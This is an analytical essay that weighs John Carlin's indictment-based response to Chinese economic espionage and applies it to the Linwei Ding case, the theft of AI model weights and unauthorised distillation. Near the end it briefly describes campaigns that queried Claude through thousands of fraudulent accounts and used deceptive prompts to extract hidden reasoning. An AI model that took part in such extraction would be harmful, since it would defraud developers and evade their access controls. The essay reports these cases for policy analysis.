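Goldsmith and Williams think the publicity does harm, because when Washington announces huge losses and then punishes almost nobody, other countries learn that stealing from Americans is safe. Carlin also fears sending that message, but he believes the government sends it by staying silent. He told *60 Minutes* that without the indictment the United States would be a "paper tiger". Both views can be right, since an indictment is probably better than silence if penalties follow and may be worse if they never do.

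Some critics would rather the government spent its effort on better defences. Carlin answered at Harvard that a defender must protect every weak point all the time, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. But in the same speech he cited a government list of 30 known software flaws that hackers used in as many as 85 percent of attacks on critical infrastructure organisations. Some of the flaws had been public for years, one of them since 2006. If that figure is right, ordinary maintenance would have stopped many attacks. There is still little reason to choose between prosecution and better defences, because maintenance would have done less against a military unit willing to try another route, and the money spent on prosecutors would not otherwise have paid for companies' software updates.

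The complaint about sanctions is the most damaging, and Carlin makes it himself. Almost four years after the executive order, he pointed out that the Treasury had still not used it against Chinese economic espionage. "Where's Treasury?" he asked. By then the United States had used the order's powers over hacking by Iran, North Korea and Russia. In December 2018 the Justice Department wanted sanctions to accompany its charges, but the Treasury objected, and Goldsmith and Williams cite a report that Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin feared for the trade talks with Beijing. There was a real cost to weigh, since China could retaliate against American companies that depend on its market. (The Commerce Department did restrict exports to a Chinese chipmaker accused of benefiting from theft, which Carlin praised.)

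The Treasury has since sanctioned several Chinese hacking contractors, including one in January 2025 over the break-ins at US telecommunications companies. But those break-ins look like traditional espionage, and a contractor has much less to lose than a manufacturer that sells abroad. By Carlin's reasoning, the United States never properly tried the strategy, because it threatened heavy sanctions, got a promise, and did not impose them when the promise failed. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it does little to justify continuing to rely on indictments, because the reasons for withholding sanctions in 2018 still apply.

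Carlin replied to the magazine's verdict that nobody proposes to give up preventing homicide because "homicides are still committed". He is right that continued hacking doesn't prove the charges useless, since there might have been more without them. The magazine's main examples, ransomware and the telecommunications break-ins, also aren't the commercial theft that the 2014 charges were meant to stop. But police arrest a large share of murderers, while very few of the state-backed hackers charged by American prosecutors have been arrested. The comparison also implies a lower standard for success than the one Carlin set in 2014, when he said that success would mean having no more criminal charges to bring. He now hopes to raise attackers' costs enough to "reduce the number of people being hit".

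### The scientists

A mistaken charge can ruin someone who lives in the United States, though it does little harm to an officer in Shanghai. In October 2014 federal agents arrested Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the National Weather Service in Ohio. Prosecutors accused her of taking restricted data about American dams and lying about a meeting with a Chinese official. They dropped the case in March 2015, shortly before trial. Two months later agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, who chaired the physics department at Temple University in Philadelphia. Prosecutors accused him of sending Chinese colleagues the design of an American company's device for making superconducting films. They dropped those charges too, after other physicists explained that his emails concerned different technology.

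Chen and Xi could expose the mistakes because they were there to answer the charges. A similar mistake in an indictment of people who never leave China may never come to light.

Carlin headed the National Security Division during both cases, but local US Attorneys' offices brought them, and neither defendant faced the kind of espionage charge that needs Washington's approval. It is not established whether he reviewed either case beforehand. In 2016 Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates required national security prosecutors in Washington to oversee every case that touched on national security, whatever the charge. This gave Carlin's division more control over cases like Chen's and Xi's, though his part in the decision is unclear. The change was a sensible correction to a system that Carlin had built, as he put it in Baker's presence, to "unleash the creativity" of prosecutors around the country.

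Carlin did not create the China Initiative, the Justice Department programme that critics most often associate with wrongful accusations of this kind. He left the department in October 2016 (WGBH, 2016), and Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the programme in November 2018. It was meant to fight the theft of trade secrets, but it also pursued academics for failing to disclose Chinese ties, and several of those cases collapsed. The department ended the programme in February 2022, conceding that grouping cases under China's name had contributed to a perception of bias.

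Carlin had a looser connection with the programme. A few months after its launch he praised the division's "enormously successful work" and its detailed cases on China. His example was the capture of a Chinese intelligence officer, rather than the pursuit of academics. He was back in the department's leadership for the programme's last year, but it is unclear whether he defended it or helped to end it. In 2014 he had told the Brookings audience that his strategy was "aimed at the crime" and not at any particular country, which is hard to reconcile with a programme named after one country.

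## What his arguments mean for AI research and model weights

Carlin built his case on the theft of trade secrets such as pipe designs and a process for making white pigment. AI companies hold secrets that also cost a great deal to develop and are often much easier to copy. Carlin has advised one of these companies on protecting its secrets.

In May 2023 Carlin guest-hosted a legal podcast and interviewed Chris Inglis, the first US National Cyber Director, who had supported the 2014 indictment as an intelligence official. CAFE's show notes, *AI & National Security (with John Carlin & Chris Inglis)* (2023), list Inglis's topics, including the use of AI in hacking and an AI arms race between the United States, China and Russia. Carlin was asking the questions, so the episode is poor evidence of his opinions.

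A year later OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. OpenAI (2024) named Carlin among the outside experts it would retain to support the work. Paul, Weiss says he gave cybersecurity advice and developed recommendations for the committee. That September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced tighter separation of information inside the company, more staff for round-the-clock security, and a possible industry body for sharing intelligence about threats. The last idea resembles Carlin's old advice that victims should talk, but OpenAI did not say who had proposed it. OpenAI also accuses Chinese developers of copying its models, so Carlin has worked for one side in that dispute.

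According to a Harvard Law School article, Carlin is optimistic that society can "innovate our way out" of cybersecurity risks, partly by designing protections into new technology instead of patching holes later. Neither that article nor his firm's biography includes his views on stolen model weights, distillation or Linwei Ding's theft of Google's AI secrets, so applying his arguments to them is an inference, and he might disagree with the conclusions.

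### The Google engineer

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI supercomputers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives the prosecutors' account of what he did. For almost a year from 21 May 2022, he copied confidential files into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. About three weeks after the first upload, the head of a Chinese start-up began emailing him about a job as its chief technology officer, at roughly $14,800 a month. By May 2023 Ding had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to build software for managing AI supercomputers. One of its documents mentioned his experience with Google's platform and included the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

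Google logged file transfers, ran a system meant to catch leaks and limited network access for employees travelling in China. Google still took about 19 months to find the first uploads. According to the indictment, turning the files into notes and PDFs helped Ding avoid immediate detection. Google's security staff noticed him in early December 2023, when he uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. At the end of the month, Google learned that Ding had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. It also discovered that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office door while he was abroad. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

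In January 2026 a San Francisco jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Prosecutors had sorted the secrets into seven categories and charged each twice, as theft of trade secrets and as economic espionage. Both charges required the jury to find that Google had taken reasonable measures to protect the files. Ding's lawyers said it had not, because more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that he never used, transferred or tried to sell any of them. For economic espionage, the jury also had to find that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese state. Prosecutors pointed to his plans to work with state-controlled bodies and his application to a government talent programme, in which he promised to help China reach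 international standards in computing power.

Early on, Judge Vince Chhabria called it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state and not just himself, as Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reported. He still let the espionage charges go to trial, ruling that the law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored the theft, or the thief to have handed anything over.

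After the trial, Judge Chhabria's main objection was timing. Prosecutors had told the jury that the theft ran from May 2022 to April 2023, but their evidence that Ding wanted to work with state bodies came from the following autumn. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* describes a hearing at which they argued that Ding had also downloaded the files to his own laptop in December 2023. Chhabria answered that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft. In August 2026 he threw out all seven espionage convictions. He wrote that the evidence suggested only that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

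The seven theft convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts. Ding is also appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

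The ruling shows how badly the economic espionage law fits much of the theft Carlin warns about. If China mostly rewards thieves afterwards, with grants and contracts, a thief may copy the files before thinking about the state at all. Xiaorong You, who stole the can-coating formulas, had at least received Chinese state money, while Ding had only applied for it. Even Carlin's looser idea of state-backed theft hardly covers Ding, since the trial produced no sign that his Chinese colleagues had government ties. The case is good evidence that insiders take AI secrets to build Chinese start-ups, but it does little to show that the Chinese government is behind such thefts.

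Ding's case also casts doubt on deterrence. Unlike the officers in Shanghai, he could be arrested, and his sentence was about as long as the time Dejan Karabasevic served in Austria for selling the turbine code. An engineer who hopes to found a company on a decade of Google's work might accept that risk.

Washington then penalised companies that stood to gain, which was closer to what Carlin had asked for. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan; on MiraclePlus, the start-up incubator that had provided its seed capital; and on three entities linked to MiraclePlus, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The department appears to have relied on the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which it first used in February 2026 against a Russian broker of stolen secrets, according to King & Spalding's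 *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

Nobody had to prove to a jury that Ding meant to help the Chinese state. Zhisuan, a start-up, probably has little foreign business to lose, but the penalty on MiraclePlus gives other Chinese investors a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified "necessary measures" in response and said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

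### Stealing a finished model

Ding took designs for chips and data centres. A thief who took a model's weights would have the finished product.

Stealing model weights fits Carlin's picture of theft in most respects even better than stealing a pipe design does. A developer spends a great deal to produce the weights, keeps them secret and loses its advantage if a rival gets a copy. The rival needs only enough computers to run the model, not a factory or engineers who understand how it was made. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, a large training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and US export controls have left Chinese developers well behind in computing power. Those developers would therefore gain a lot by skipping the training.

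But prosecution can repair very little of the damage. No American court can make someone in China delete a file, and whoever holds one copy can make more. This is also true of pipe designs, but turning a stolen design into a rival product can take years, which leaves time for lawsuits, import bans and sanctions. Stolen weights are useful as soon as the thief has the computers to run them.

They also go out of date quickly. Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, testified to a congressional commission that Chinese models have tended to trail the American leaders by about half a year (Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). So a thief would get much of the benefit within months, whereas 44 months passed between Ding's first upload and his conviction. The prospect of heavy sanctions might still deter a thief, but a conviction years later would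 do almost nothing for the victim.

The military value of weights causes a different problem for Carlin's distinction between spying and theft, which depends on who benefits. Lohn testified that the leading models are starting to give a tactical advantage, especially in hacking. Anthropic had not released its Mythos model to the public at the time, so China would have had to steal the model to learn what it could do. AI developers also hold lists of thousands of newly found software flaws, which any intelligence service would want.

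If a Chinese spy agency stole a model like Mythos to find out how dangerous it was, that would be traditional espionage by Carlin's test, and the National Security Agency would presumably want to do the same to a secret Chinese model. If the agency then gave the weights to a Chinese AI company, it would be the kind of theft Carlin condemns. The theft itself would look the same to investigators in both cases. Greg Austin objected to the 2014 charges on the grounds that the Chinese military had security reasons to break into defence suppliers. His objection was hard to apply to a steelworkers' union, but it is much stronger for a model that can find ways into military networks.

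Carlin could reply that prosecutors should wait for evidence that a company received the weights. But that evidence might not appear until the company released a product, and further training could make the stolen model hard to recognise. Even if a company received the weights, the theft could still serve a military purpose. CNAS reports that the Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a private firm on a system that runs on a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

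It is not obvious that China wants American weights badly enough to steal them. Lohn thinks its motives were limited until recently and are still mixed. In his account, American companies are racing to build the most capable systems at any cost, while Chinese companies try to reach the most users with free models that are good enough. Beijing blocks American AI services, and as of April 2026 it had not bought the advanced chips that Washington had recently agreed to sell. It also worries that foreign models may carry their makers' opinions or hidden triggers, so it might hesitate to rely on stolen American weights, though it could still study them. But Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of chips, and the state has tempted or coerced AI researchers into moving to China. Carlin's claim that Beijing chooses an industry and then acquires the technology fits AI well,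 but theft is only one of its methods.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well the laboratories would resist theft. CNAS says American developers spend heavily on protecting weights, including on programmes to catch insiders. Lohn calls many of them relatively new companies with little experience of sophisticated spying, and mentions that Anthropic had recently leaked some of its own code. Neither CNAS nor Lohn tested anyone's defences. The Ding case supports Lohn's more pessimistic view, because Google is a well-established company and still missed the removal of more than a thousand files. However, weights are much larger than PDFs, so a transfer should be easier to spot.

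Carlin's remark about designing protections in from the start is more useful for model weights than his case for indictments, because punishment comes too late to help the victim. His complaint that this is "not a fair fight" still applies, and it is a good reason for the government to help AI companies. Lohn wants Congress to demand assurances that AI developers can protect their technology before supporting them with energy, finance or lighter regulation. This is reasonable, and Carlin's argument supports it, because if the theft of a company's secrets harms the whole country, the company should not decide alone how carefully to guard them.

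### Copying a model by asking it questions

A developer can also acquire some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the developer sends a stronger model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. It can also have the stronger model write out its reasoning, remove errors from training data or grade the weaker model's work. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and OpenAI offers customers tools to do this. The American complaint is about Chinese companies that distil other companies' models without permission, often through false accounts, to build competing models.

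In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, according to CNAS. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the exchanges totalled between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek is thought to have used in refining its R1 model, and concludes that each company's share would be larger "by orders of magnitude". This overstates the difference, since an equal three-way split would give each company between 8 and 21 times as much.

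Nobody knows how much distillation helped Chinese models. CNAS points out that a proper test would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied answers, and outsiders have neither the data nor the money to do that. Chinese models do better on science and coding tests than on abstract puzzles. Distillation might produce that pattern, but so would Chinese companies caring more about science and coding. The best evidence is indirect. Competitive companies went to a lot of trouble to get the answers, so they probably found them useful.

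The White House took up the complaint in a memorandum of 23 April 2026, saying that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. It also committed to sharing intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), which would direct the government to identify and punish the companies responsible. Lohn doubted that the bill was strong enough to deter model theft.

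The title also assumes that distillation is theft, which is not settled. Lohn testified that it is uncertain whether distillation breaks the laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage. In the developers' favour, the distillers lied about who they were and evaded bans on their use of the models, and American trade-secret law counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. The distillers also saved themselves research that others had paid for. Against this, the law allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it was made, and a developer can hardly call its models' answers secret when it sells them to millions of customers. American developers also trained their models on much of the public internet, often without asking the people who wrote it.

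Most of this is probably better described as fraud than theft. The exception is a model's step-by-step reasoning, which many developers hide. Extracting it with deceptive prompts is much closer to stealing a trade secret.

Carlin said that a rival who wants a company's pipe can buy it or steal the design. Distilling an AI model is in between. The distiller buys access to the model under a false name and trains another model on its outputs. This meets Carlin's condition that a competitor should benefit at the victim's expense, but it is doubtful that the distiller has taken the design.

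His other premises give less support. He relied on the fact that no state publicly defends stealing designs for its companies, but a state could easily defend distillation, since American companies do it and sell tools for it. He also relied on the American ban on spying for commercial advantage, but that ban restrains intelligence agencies, not private AI developers. The accused are companies, and CNAS thinks their similar methods may mean that they coordinated, but coordination would not show that the government was directing them. Xi's 2015 pledge doesn't help either, because it covered only hacking that a government carries out or knowingly supports.

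Carlin wanted victims to share what they knew, and this practical idea applies to AI better than the rest of his thinking. Distillation is hard to detect because no single company sees all of it. A distiller can spread its questions across OpenAI's own service and several cloud providers, some of which promise not to show customers' conversations to the model's developer. Legal limits also make it difficult for AI companies to share information with each other. Government help with this would be useful whether or not a court ever called distillation theft.

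Sanctions could work better against the accused companies than against military hackers, because the companies want foreign customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on their cloud services, and the US government could cut off that business. But this would also cut off American customers. Lohn notes that even major US companies use Chinese models, because they can run them on their own servers without sending sensitive data to an American AI developer.
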